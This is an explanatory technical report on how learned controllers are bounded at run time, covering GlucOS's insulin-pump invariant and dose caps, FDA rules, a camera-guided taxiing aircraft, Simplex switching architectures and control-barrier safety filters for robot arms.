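Exercise raises insulin sensitivity because the body then uses glucose without needing insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues describe a jogger who becomes twice as sensitive, so that a normal dose lowers glucose twice as far as expected. A badly placed pump can have a similar effect if it delivers insulin into a vein instead of under the skin, because the insulin then reaches the blood at once. A user who enters too low a sensitivity in the settings creates the same mismatch without any change in the body.

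The user in the earlier examples needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dl. When their glucose is 210 and the target is 110, the trusted controller calculates that they need 2 units. If the user is running and each unit now lowers glucose by 100, those 2 units would lower it to 10. In practice the controller recalculates every five minutes and would cut its doses as glucose fell, but the insulin already delivered would keep acting for hours.

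### The biological invariant

GlucOS therefore checks the trusted controller's assumptions against what the user's body does. Every five minutes it calculates how much glucose should have changed over a 30-minute window and compares the result with the sensor readings. If glucose fell over 30 mg/dl further than calculated, GlucOS stops delivering insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues call this condition the biological invariant (an invariant is a condition that should always hold), and they took the threshold from clinical work on glucose sensors. The condition is

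calculated change − actual change ≤ 30 mg/dl

Each change is the later level minus the earlier one, so a fall is negative.

Suppose that 0.9 units of insulin act on the user during the half hour. Of these, 0.5 offset the body's background glucose, and the other 0.4 should lower the level by 20 mg/dl, so the calculated change is −20. The sensor shows a change of −60. The difference, −20 − (−60) = 40, exceeds the limit of 30, so GlucOS stops the insulin. A true sensitivity of about 94 mg/dl per unit, nearly double the setting of 50, would explain the fall.

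The paper's main text calls both quantities drops, but its appendix uses the signed definition. The signs matter because if the quantities were positive drops of 20 and 60, the difference would be −40 and the dangerous fall would pass.

GlucOS takes no action when glucose ends up higher than calculated. Food often causes such a rise, and high glucose is less immediately dangerous than low glucose.

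The check can miss a change in sensitivity because it responds only to the size of the fall in glucose. If the same user's sensitivity doubles while only background insulin is acting, glucose falls 25 mg/dl further than calculated in half an hour, which is within the check's threshold. At this rate, glucose would drop from 130 to 70 mg/dl in 72 minutes, so the user would depend on the low-glucose alert and the shut-off threshold. Even when the check detects a fall, the fall has already happened, so the user may still have to eat sugar.

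### How sensor and pump errors affect the check

GlucOS cannot observe the true glucose level. Its designers allow for errors of up to 10% in the sensor and 1% in the pump. The pump error hardly matters here because 1% of 0.9 units changes the calculated level by less than half a milligram per decilitre.

The sensor error is much larger. Suppose the fall of 60 mg/dl in the example came from readings of 160 and 100. The true starting level could be from 145 to 178, and the true final level from 91 to 111. The true fall is therefore between 34 and 87 mg/dl, which is 14 to 67 more than calculated, so the user may or may not have crossed the threshold of 30.

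A designer has to decide whether a missed violation or a false alarm is worse. GlucOS's printed formula multiplies the later reading by 0.9 and the earlier one by 1.1, which assumes nearly the largest fall that the readings allow. In the example this gives a change of 90 − 176 = −86, and the check fails by a wide margin. The formula makes the check miss few real violations, but false alarms become likely. With two equal readings of 160 and a calculated change of zero, the formula gives a fall of 32 and the check stops the insulin, although the readings match the calculated change exactly.

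Venugopalan and colleagues say their proof shows that a violation of the measured condition implies a violation of the real one. The printed margins guarantee nearly the opposite, that the real condition holds whenever the measured one does. The printed insulin terms also seem to have a sign error, because they predict rising glucose for a user on steady background insulin. The app's code may therefore differ from the printed formula.

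### Ninety days of stops

Existing simulators don't support changes in physiology, so the group reviewed 90 days of data instead of testing the invariant in simulation. The data came from Bob, the person who uses the full system, and ran from 29 May to 27 August 2024. There were about 1,600 violations, which took up 9.0% of the time. Forty-nine of them lasted 30 minutes or more, and the longest lasted 65 minutes.

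The 1,600 violations were 9.0% of the checks, so GlucOS made about 17,800 checks. Ninety days contain 25,920 five-minute steps, so it may not have had usable data at every step. At five minutes each, the violations add up to about an hour and a half a day without insulin delivery.

It is unclear how many of these stops were needless. The researchers examined one week by hand and found that exercise had caused all five violations in it. An average week had about 124 failed checks, so the five are probably separate episodes, similar to the long runs, which occurred about four times a week. But even if every long run lasted 65 minutes, well over half of the failed checks came in shorter runs. Brief exercise may have caused some of those, and sensor noise others. A stop during exercise is also needless if glucose would have stayed above 70 without it.

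Needless stops do little harm if they are short. Five minutes without background insulin eventually raises the glucose of this report's example user by about 4 mg/dl, and 65 minutes raises it by about 54 mg/dl, which the controller can correct afterwards. An undetected overdose, by contrast, could be fatal. Short stops also don't disturb the user, because GlucOS sends an alert only after two hours. The F-16's false recoveries were a bigger problem because they could lead pilots to turn the system off.

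If the readings satisfy the condition again within two hours, normal dosing resumes. After two hours, GlucOS alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. The pump then delivers only the minimum insulin the body needs, and the user decides on anything more. Only the user can switch automatic dosing back on. The group based the two-hour limit on clinical guidance for exercise with type 1 diabetes. A longer violation suggests a cause that won't pass by itself, such as a wrong setting. No violation in the 90 days lasted long enough to test the switch to manual dosing.

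### Caps on active insulin and background rate

OpenAPS and its successors limit both active insulin (insulin that has yet to act) and the temporary background rate that the program may set.

iAPS's *OpenAPS Main Settings*, the documentation of an iPhone successor, explains the limits on the rate. By default, the program may not exceed three times the highest background rate in the user's daily schedule, or four times the rate scheduled for the current hour. In its example, a user called Bill has a scheduled rate of 1 unit an hour at 7 am and a highest rate of 2 units an hour in the evening. At 7 am the two limits are 6 and 4 units an hour. The lower one applies, as OpenAPS's *Going beyond low glucose suspend mode*, an older guide, shows with similar numbers.

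That guide also starts the cap on active insulin at zero, which in effect lets a new user's system reduce insulin but not add any beyond the normal background. Users can raise the cap after several days or weeks, once they are comfortable with the system. This is a cautious way to introduce any controller, because users see it work before they give it more authority.

AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* suggests capping active insulin at an average meal dose plus three times the highest background rate. For its example user, whose meal doses are 6 units, the cap is 9 units. Users can't set caps above the app's hard limits, which depend on the type of patient.

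| Patient type | Active insulin, units | Background rate, units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 3 | 2 |
| Teenager | 7 | 5 |
| Adult | 12 | 10 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 25 | 12 |
| Pregnant | 40 | 25 |

The hard limits guard against errors in the entered rates, which the multipliers would amplify. If Bill typed 20 instead of 2 as his evening rate, three times his highest rate would be 60 units an hour, but AndroidAPS caps an adult's maximum rate at 10.

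All of these caps still allow a dangerous overdose. Without food, 9 units would lower the example user's glucose by 450 mg/dl. The caps have to be this high because large meals need that much insulin. They also limit units rather than the effect on glucose, so they don't tighten when exercise doubles a user's insulin sensitivity and 9 units act like 18.

OpenAPS can adjust for changing insulin sensitivity by scaling its doses, and the older guide's settings limit the scaling factor to between 0.7 and 1.2. A jogger whose sensitivity has doubled would need a factor of 0.5, below the minimum. The narrow range limits the effect of a wrong sensitivity estimate, but it also rules out large adjustments when they are needed. GlucOS's invariant handles this case better than a cap because it measures the insulin's effect.

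### Commercial systems and the US rule

The Omnipod 5, a commercial system from Insulet, lets the user announce exercise by turning on a feature called Activity. This reduces insulin delivery and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dl, according to an FDA summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics. The user can turn it on early enough for active insulin to fall before exercise starts, whereas GlucOS detects exercise only from its effect. But users can forget to announce exercise, and announcements don't cover problems such as a badly placed pump, so the two methods would work well together.

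The Omnipod 5 also caps insulin delivery at the preprogrammed background rate after 20 minutes without sensor data. This fallback is safe only if that rate is right for the user at that moment.

FDA's *Product Classification* defines a narrower type of device that can only suspend and resume insulin delivery. It cannot add extra doses, whatever it calculates, but it can leave a user with too little insulin by suspending delivery needlessly. This limit is one-sided, like the power limit on the heated robot parts.

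The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the US requirements for programs that calculate insulin doses and command a separate pump. The agency first applied them in December 2019, to Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ. The FDA (2025) cleared Omnipod 5's algorithm under the same rule. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) to Medtronic covers software that predicts low glucose.

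The rule contains no maximum dose, rate or budget. It requires the manufacturer to do the following, among other things:

- provide clinical data that represent the intended users and the situations in which they will use the device
- show that every hazard has a control and that each control works in the final design
- document how those controls affect the device's essential performance
- keep treatment safe when a connection fails or incoming data fall outside the specified bounds
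- record commands, malfunctions and alarms.

The third requirement makes the manufacturer examine the downsides of its limits as well as what they prevent. The rule treats learned controllers the same as others, so a manufacturer could propose a running budget, a cap or another kind of limit, and would have to justify its size.

Leaving out a number is reasonable, since a safe dose for an adult could kill a child. But the strength of the protection then depends on the manufacturer's evidence and the FDA's review of it. Clinical studies are unlikely to include many rare faults, and the FDA can require further data collection after a device goes on sale. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned that incorrect calculations and commands could still occur, as MobiHealthNews reported.

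### A neural network that imitates a tested controller

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia limited a learned controller in another way by training it to imitate one they had already tested. They published a randomised crossover trial of this "neural-net artificial pancreas" in 2024. The original controller, UMPC, uses model predictive control, which predicts the effects of possible doses with a mathematical model and chooses the best dose. The trial's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of UMPC.

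In the crossover trial, each participant used both controllers in random order and so served as their own comparison. Fifteen adults took part, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. They attended supervised hotel sessions and used a research pump and a commercial glucose sensor (Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* describes the equipment). The 2026 review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* gives the results.

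| Measure | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dl | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dl | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Computation needed | one-sixth | all |

The network's advantage is that it could run on a device with little computing power, such as the pump itself. The team did not design it to control glucose better, and it did not. Kovatchev discusses the trial's finding of comparable safety in *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, but a trial of fifteen people in a hotel can reveal only common problems.

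Much of the protection in this trial came from the staff who supervised the sessions and from the earlier testing of UMPC. Training the network to imitate UMPC does not limit the dose it gives for an input unlike any in the training data, so the network still needs a cap or a budget when it runs. A faithful copy also reproduces UMPC's mistakes, so if UMPC would give too much insulin to someone whose sensitivity had suddenly doubled, the network would too.

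A later trial tested a much smaller network in participants' homes. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that six adults spent a week on their usual care and a week on a system called AIDANET. They began under supervision in a house or hotel, according to the protocol, *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* (2024).

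*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, reports that the network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. It also reports that average glucose fell from 168 mg/dl in usual care to 161 mg/dl on AIDANET, and that participants spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dl. When they announced no meals, their glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time.

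The researchers also found that the network's doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units in 99% of cases, and not at all when glucose was below 70 mg/dl. For the example user, 0.0317 units changes glucose by 1.6 mg/dl. If the network erred by that much in the same direction every five minutes, the errors would add up to 0.38 units, or 19 mg/dl, in an hour. The researchers state no bound for the remaining 1% of cases, which amount to about three doses a day at one dose every five minutes. A running budget for deviations from the original algorithm's doses would cap both the accumulated errors and the rare large ones. But the pump would then have to run the original algorithm too, and the small network is useful partly because it avoids that.

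### When the sensor is wrong

Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026), in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, studied RL4BG, a controller that uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. They found it vulnerable to both severe sensor failures and subtler, longer-lasting errors, either of which could arise by accident or through an attack. They recommend training such controllers to withstand abnormal readings of both kinds.

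Better training may reduce the harm, but it doesn't cap the dose in cases the training missed. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control and a limiter. A limiter can bound the dose whatever the learned part computes, but a faulty sensor can cause errors in both if they share it.

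GlucOS has this weakness too. If a sensor sticks at 200 mg/dl, the learned model and the trusted controller both respond to a high glucose level that may not exist. The invariant doesn't stop them, because a reading that stays high while insulin acts looks like a rise from food. GlucOS assumes that sensors stay within their normal error and are not attacked, so detecting a faulty sensor requires a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick test.

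Protection can also come from the insulin itself. Nanowerk's *Dual closed-loop insulin system adds chemical safeguard to protect against dangerous overdoses* (2026) describes a pump system that uses insulin whose action depends on the surrounding glucose level. This response doesn't depend on the sensor or the controller's settings, so it could still work when both are wrong. The evidence so far comes from diabetic rats, in which the system reduced hypoglycaemia from 4.01% to 0.52%.

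## An aircraft that taxies by camera: when to switch to a trusted controller

Unlike an insulin pump, which cannot remove a dose it has delivered, an aircraft on the ground can usually stop. Collins Aerospace and its partners relied on this in a demonstration for DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network guided an aircraft along a runway by camera, while conventional programs monitored its position and could slow or stop it. This limit is a switch from the network to the conventional programs, so its timing matters. Switching too late lets the aircraft leave the pavement, and switching too early stops it needlessly on a runway that others may be waiting to use.

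### Four monitors and three commands

The team built the demonstration on Deep Taxi, a Boeing research platform. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate.

Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that ordinary certification doesn't suit such a network. Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, developers are expected to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers can't trace a network's code to requirements, so they can't rule out unintended behavior. The team accepted that the network might behave in unintended ways and designed the rest of the system to keep that behavior from endangering the aircraft.

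Four monitors ran alongside the network.

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings to estimate the distance from the centreline. The system prefers this estimate when it is available.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best recent estimate. The system uses it when the other two are unavailable.
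- The confidence monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after it has slowed or stopped.

The inertial monitor is the last choice because a constant error of only 0.01 m/s² puts its position estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The vision monitor depends on a camera image, as the network does, so glare or a dirty lens could cause errors in both but would not affect GPS or inertial readings.

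The team generated two programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. One selects the most reliable estimate, and the other uses it to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The trusted fallback therefore controls only the aircraft's speed and doesn't correct its course. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which can make a halt unnecessary.

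The choice of command depends on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest. If it is heading 3 degrees away from the centreline and needs 30 metres to stop, it will move another 1.6 metres sideways before it stops. To keep it within 10 metres of the centreline, the halt command must come by the time it is 8.4 metres away, or 6.4 metres if the position estimate could be wrong by 2 metres.

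To produce failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. He describes individual runs and gives no failure rates, so the results show that the switch can work but not how often it would needlessly stop a well-trained network.

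Cofer also asks whether engineers can always make the monitors and the fallback easier to verify than the network. They probably can when the task is to stay near a centreline, because GPS and brakes are enough. Spotting an unexpected obstacle is harder, because the monitor then needs some of the perception the network was meant to provide.

### The standard behind the design

The team followed ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for keeping drones' flight behaviour within safe bounds when their software contains "complex functions", which include learned components.

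*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes the standard's principles. Under the standard, the learned component's output counts as untrusted even when its inputs are reliable, and run time assurance includes a switch to a trusted fallback. The fallback may operate the aircraft with some restrictions. Developers certify the monitor separately, as conventional software.

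According to Cofer, the aim is for the FAA to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that developers can update the learned function without recertifying the whole vehicle. In 2020 this was a goal for the standard, and the FAA had not agreed to it.

He and Schumann extended the design in their own simulated taxiing system, which had two networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors when the aircraft was far out on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the monitor switches to another that suits the conditions, and uses the fallback only if there is none. This can keep the aircraft moving, but it requires knowing in advance where each network performs well.

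### The Simplex architecture and the last safe moment

F3269 describes a form of the Simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller, a trusted controller and a rule for switching between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of its co-authors, and cites his 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity". *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1994 paper by Sha and others. Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment.

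If the switching rule checks only that the next state is safe, it may switch too late for the trusted controller to prevent a failure, as with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour.

A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. The system carries out the model's command only if every state that command could lead to, allowing for disturbances such as wind, is recoverable. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, either the command passes this check and the next state is also recoverable, or it fails and the trusted controller takes over in time. The same holds at every later step, so the plant stays safe whatever the model commands.

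For an aircraft approaching an obstacle, the trusted controller is the brakes. If the aircraft moves at speed *v*, the brakes take *t* seconds to respond and they slow it by *a* metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the aircraft covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while they slow it to a stop. It must therefore switch to the trusted controller at least 30 metres before the obstacle.

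This assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. If the model could accelerate the aircraft at 1 m/s² during that half second, the aircraft could reach 10.5 m/s before braking, and the switch would have to come at 32.7 metres. A cap on acceleration can therefore let the model keep control for longer.

The monitor also takes readings only at intervals. If it takes one every 0.2 seconds, the aircraft can travel 2 metres between readings, so the monitor has to switch by 32 metres. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues include this interval in the switching condition when they prove that drones with untrusted controllers stay safe. Their proofs also show how often the monitor must take readings.

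The table shows how the stopping distance affects the model's share of control, measured as the part of a 100-metre approach the aircraft can travel before the switch. The table leaves out acceleration and the time between readings.

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Last safe distance | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 30 m | 70% |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 2 m/s² | 40 m | 60% |
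| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 55 m | 45% |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 1 m/s² | 65 m | 35% |
| 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 9 m | 91% |

The model is the same in every row, so better brakes or a faster computer can give it more control without further training. Speed matters most because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, which is why the slow command was so useful in the taxiing demonstration.

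### Checking at run time that a recovery exists

Simplex normally requires engineers to prove beforehand which states the trusted controller can recover from. This is manageable for brakes but very difficult for a group of aircraft avoiding one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check during operation. At each step, the system does the following:

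1. The model proposes a command.
2. A backup planner, which may itself be a neural network, extends the command into a plan that should end in lasting safety, such as a standstill.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and sends its first command, which is the model's.
5. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the checker sends the next command from the last plan it stored.

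Suppose the aircraft in the example moves at 10 m/s, each command lasts half a second, and braking to a stop takes 25 metres. With 30 metres left, the plan "continue for one step, then brake" just fits, so the checker stores it and the model keeps control. With 25 metres left, a new plan of that kind would need 30 metres, so it fails the check. The stored plan's next command is to brake, which stops the aircraft in exactly the distance left.

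A bad backup planner can't make this system unsafe, because the checker rejects unsafe plans. But a bad planner does reduce the model's share of control, since even a harmless command fails the check if the planner can't find a safe way to continue from it. Safety depends on the checker, its model of the plant and having a safe plan at the start.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup planner used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system had considered only two aircraft, and the networks made mistakes when there were more. The checker required at least 1,500 feet between aircraft.

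| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safely apart but turned them much farther from their routes than necessary. Black-box Simplex corrected both faults because it intervened only when no safe plan began with the requested command.

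The half-foot margin in the last row is possible only in a simulation where every position is known exactly. For real aircraft, the checker would have to simulate a range of possible positions. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds.

F-16s take longer to simulate. The group's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so it would simulate fifteen in turn less than four times faster. In the two seconds between decisions, it could check about seven seconds of flight for all fifteen, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A working system would need much more computing power, or it would keep falling back on stored plans.

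### Switching earlier than necessary

A designer who can't calculate the recoverable states exactly has to underestimate them, so the trusted controller takes over too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that this estimate limits how much freedom Simplex can give the model. If engineers assume braking of 1 m/s² because a runway may be wet, the system switches at 55 metres even on a dry day. Jäger and colleagues' system instead constructs the safe region during operation to suit the current context, and it chooses among several trusted controllers. It kept mobile robots safe when the researchers injected faults and when the robots were driven by a controller that had learned by imitation.

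A trusted controller can also intervene needlessly because it has too little information. Perception Simplex, an earlier design from Bansal's group, protects self-driving cars from obstacles that a neural network misses. A conventional program searches the readings from a lidar, a laser distance sensor, and provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. If the network has missed one, the program stops the car. But the program can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for some that are near the car's path but not in it.

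Synergistic Simplex gives the program the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The program still brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues ran each design ten times in a driving simulator with a stationary obstacle that the network had missed.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
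|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | collided every time | completed 10 of 10 routes | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | stopped every time | completed 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | stopped every time | completed 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Before overriding the driving software, the safety program can also send it information about the missed obstacle and let it plan again. In a different simulator, cars with an obstacle in their own lane completed 29 of 39 routes this way. This worked when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the zone where the safety program brakes.

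The safety proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and it covers only cases where obstacle detection alone fails. If the lane estimate is wrong too, the program may treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues describe this additional risk as marginal, arguing that a car with a wrong lane estimate is already in danger because it may drift into oncoming traffic.

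The paper's own formula allows a larger increase in the probability of failure. Suppose that a lane error alone causes failure with probability 0.2, that a missed obstacle causes it with probability 0.9 when nothing intervenes, and that a lane error misleads the safety program half the time. If both faults occur, the probability of failure is 0.20 with Perception Simplex, 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.92 with the network alone. It therefore matters how often both occur. In the simulated car, one network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so glare or an attack could well corrupt them together.

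### Guarantees with a deadline

When a controller changes during operation, a guarantee calculated for the old version may no longer hold. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) handles this by giving each controller its own safe set and tracking how much safe time is left. The system may calculate a new guarantee in the meantime, but if the time left falls to one sampling interval, it switches to a controller that stops the plant. In the aircraft example, which takes readings every 0.2 seconds, the switch happens at 32 metres, with 0.2 seconds of safe time left.

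The proof assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous. A designer has to subtract any real delay, such as the half second the brakes need, from the safe time. The designer must also verify in advance that the fallback can handle any state the aircraft may be in when the deadline arrives.

Switching before the deadline can be better than waiting for it, because a late recovery may have to be violent. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses the switching time by weighing how recoverable the robot is, how much better recovery would be than carrying on, and how abrupt the handover would be. It considers only times when a certified recovery is still possible. If the robot leaves the certified region and later returns, the method doesn't count the return as a valid time to switch, because the guarantee has already lapsed.

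### Returning control to the model

If the trusted controller never returns control to the model after one brief fault, most of the model's benefit is lost. But returning control too readily can make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

Suppose the calculation assumes braking of 2 m/s², but the brakes achieve 3 m/s². The monitor switches at 30 metres. After 0.85 seconds of braking, the aircraft is moving at 7.4 m/s with 17.6 metres left, which again equals the calculated stopping distance. A monitor that uses the same threshold for taking control and returning it now hands control back to a model that still hasn't detected the obstacle, and has to take it away again almost at once. If the monitor instead returns control only when the remaining distance is twice the calculated stopping distance, the brakes stay on for 2.1 seconds and slow the aircraft to 3.7 m/s. The wider gap between the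 thresholds prevents the rapid switching, but the model is in control for less of the time.

Nesti and colleagues used such a gap with a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. They calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the trusted controller can recover. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1, and back to the learned controller only when it falls below 0.1. When a strong push made the learned controller unstable, the trusted controller took over and steadied the pendulum, and then the learned controller resumed.

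The monitor tests the present state, although the group acknowledges that a full guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses from the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also switches to the trusted controller if the network misses its deadline, so the model loses some control but the pendulum still receives a command.

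The group's other test used a small wheeled rover in a corridor. Its trusted program limits the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle, lowers the limit to 1 m/s as the rover gets closer, and stops it if it gets closer still. A person must then acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands to as much as 2 m/s. The speed limits took effect several times, and the rover finished the course without a stop.

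The protection at the sides was weaker. Because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide, Nesti and colleagues made the side zones small to avoid many needless stops. They justified this partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, but the network is the untrusted component, and their own attack removed that limit. The rover didn't hit a wall in that run, but a designer should size the zones for the fastest speed the motors can reach.

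A return rule can also depend on the event that caused the switch. In one example that Slagel and colleagues verify, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft and returns to its untrusted controller only once the other aircraft is a set distance behind it. Their proof requires that whenever the return condition is met, the untrusted controller's operating condition is met too. Otherwise the monitor could hand over control in a state where it should immediately take it back.

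Black-box Simplex has no such gap and returns control as soon as a new plan passes the check. In a simulation with twelve robots, the checker rejected the model's command ten times, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. Alternating control did no harm there, but abrupt changes may harm a real actuator. He and Schumann therefore phase out the old controller and add rules against repeated switching. A gradual handover takes time, so the designer has to add that time to the delay and start the switch earlier when the aircraft is approaching an obstacle.

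## Robots whose commands pass through a safety filter

A safety filter changes only the dangerous part of a model's command, whereas a switch overrides the whole command. If a bottle stands between a robot arm and a cup, the filter removes only the part of the motion that would bring the arm too close to the bottle. Researchers now place such filters after the output of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models can attempt many tasks, but they have no guarantee against collisions.

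### How a control barrier function limits a command

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* calculated from the state of the plant. It is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the standard rule, which in its simplest form is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a constant, in units of 1/second, that the designer chooses. The rule lets *h* fall, but never faster than α times its current value. The permitted rate shrinks with *h*, so *h* can approach zero but not reach it.

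For a robot heading towards a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall. The rule then limits the approach speed to α times that distance. A robot 2 m away may approach at up to 2 m/s if α is 1 per second, or up to 1 m/s if α is 0.5 per second.

| α, per second | Top speed at 2 m | Top speed at 0.5 m | Shortest time from 2 m to 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 6.0 s |
| 1 | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 3.0 s |
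| 4 | 8 m/s | 2 m/s | 0.75 s |

The choice of α therefore determines how much the filter restricts the model. If the model commands a steady 1 m/s, the filter starts to slow the robot 2 m from the wall when α is 0.5, but only 25 cm from it when α is 4. A low α can also limit speed more than the brakes require. At 2 m from the wall, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop in time from 2.8 m/s, but an α of 1 allows it only 2 m/s.

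At each step, the filter finds the command *u* closest to the model's command *u*ₘ:

minimise |*u* − *u*ₘ|², subject to the rule for *h*

Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, α is 1, and the model commands 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. Only the speed towards the wall breaks the rule, so the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. The filter acts like a clamp that tightens as the robot gets closer to the wall, whereas openpilot's cap on steering torque stays the same wherever the car is.

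### A robot arm that must not touch a bottle

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested such a filter on an SO-101, a small robot arm. The arm's commands came from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. In four tabletop tasks, the arm had to place an object, such as a sugar cube into a cup, while a person moved a bottle or box across its path.

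Before each run, a second model identifies the object to avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. For each of these five, *h* measures the gap to the obstacle, and the filter finds the nearest command that satisfies all five rules. The filter runs 20 times a second, and tracking software updates the obstacle's position every fifth step.

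| Result on the real arm | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Arm touched the obstacle | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |
| Arm completed the task | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

Agarwal ran no statistical test on these counts, because the runs were few and a person moved the obstacle. A simple calculation that treats the runs as independent suggests that the drop in contacts is real, since a difference this large would appear in only about one experiment in 90 if the filter had no effect. The difference in completed tasks could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show how the filter affected task completion.

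Simulations give a better estimate. Over six patterns of obstacle movement, with more than 3,700 runs in each setting, the filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task completion hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. (These figures count a collision whenever the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre.)

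The filter changed about a quarter of the commands in simulation. That share stayed about the same when Agarwal varied the minimum change that counted, which suggests that few of the corrections were tiny. The filter was set fairly loosely, with an α of 10. If *h* is in metres, this lets the arm approach at up to 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away.

In many of the runs where the filter prevented a collision, the robot failed to finish its task. With stationary obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. One likely reason is that π0.5 issues ten commands at a time and gets no information about the filter's corrections until it computes the next ten, half a second later.

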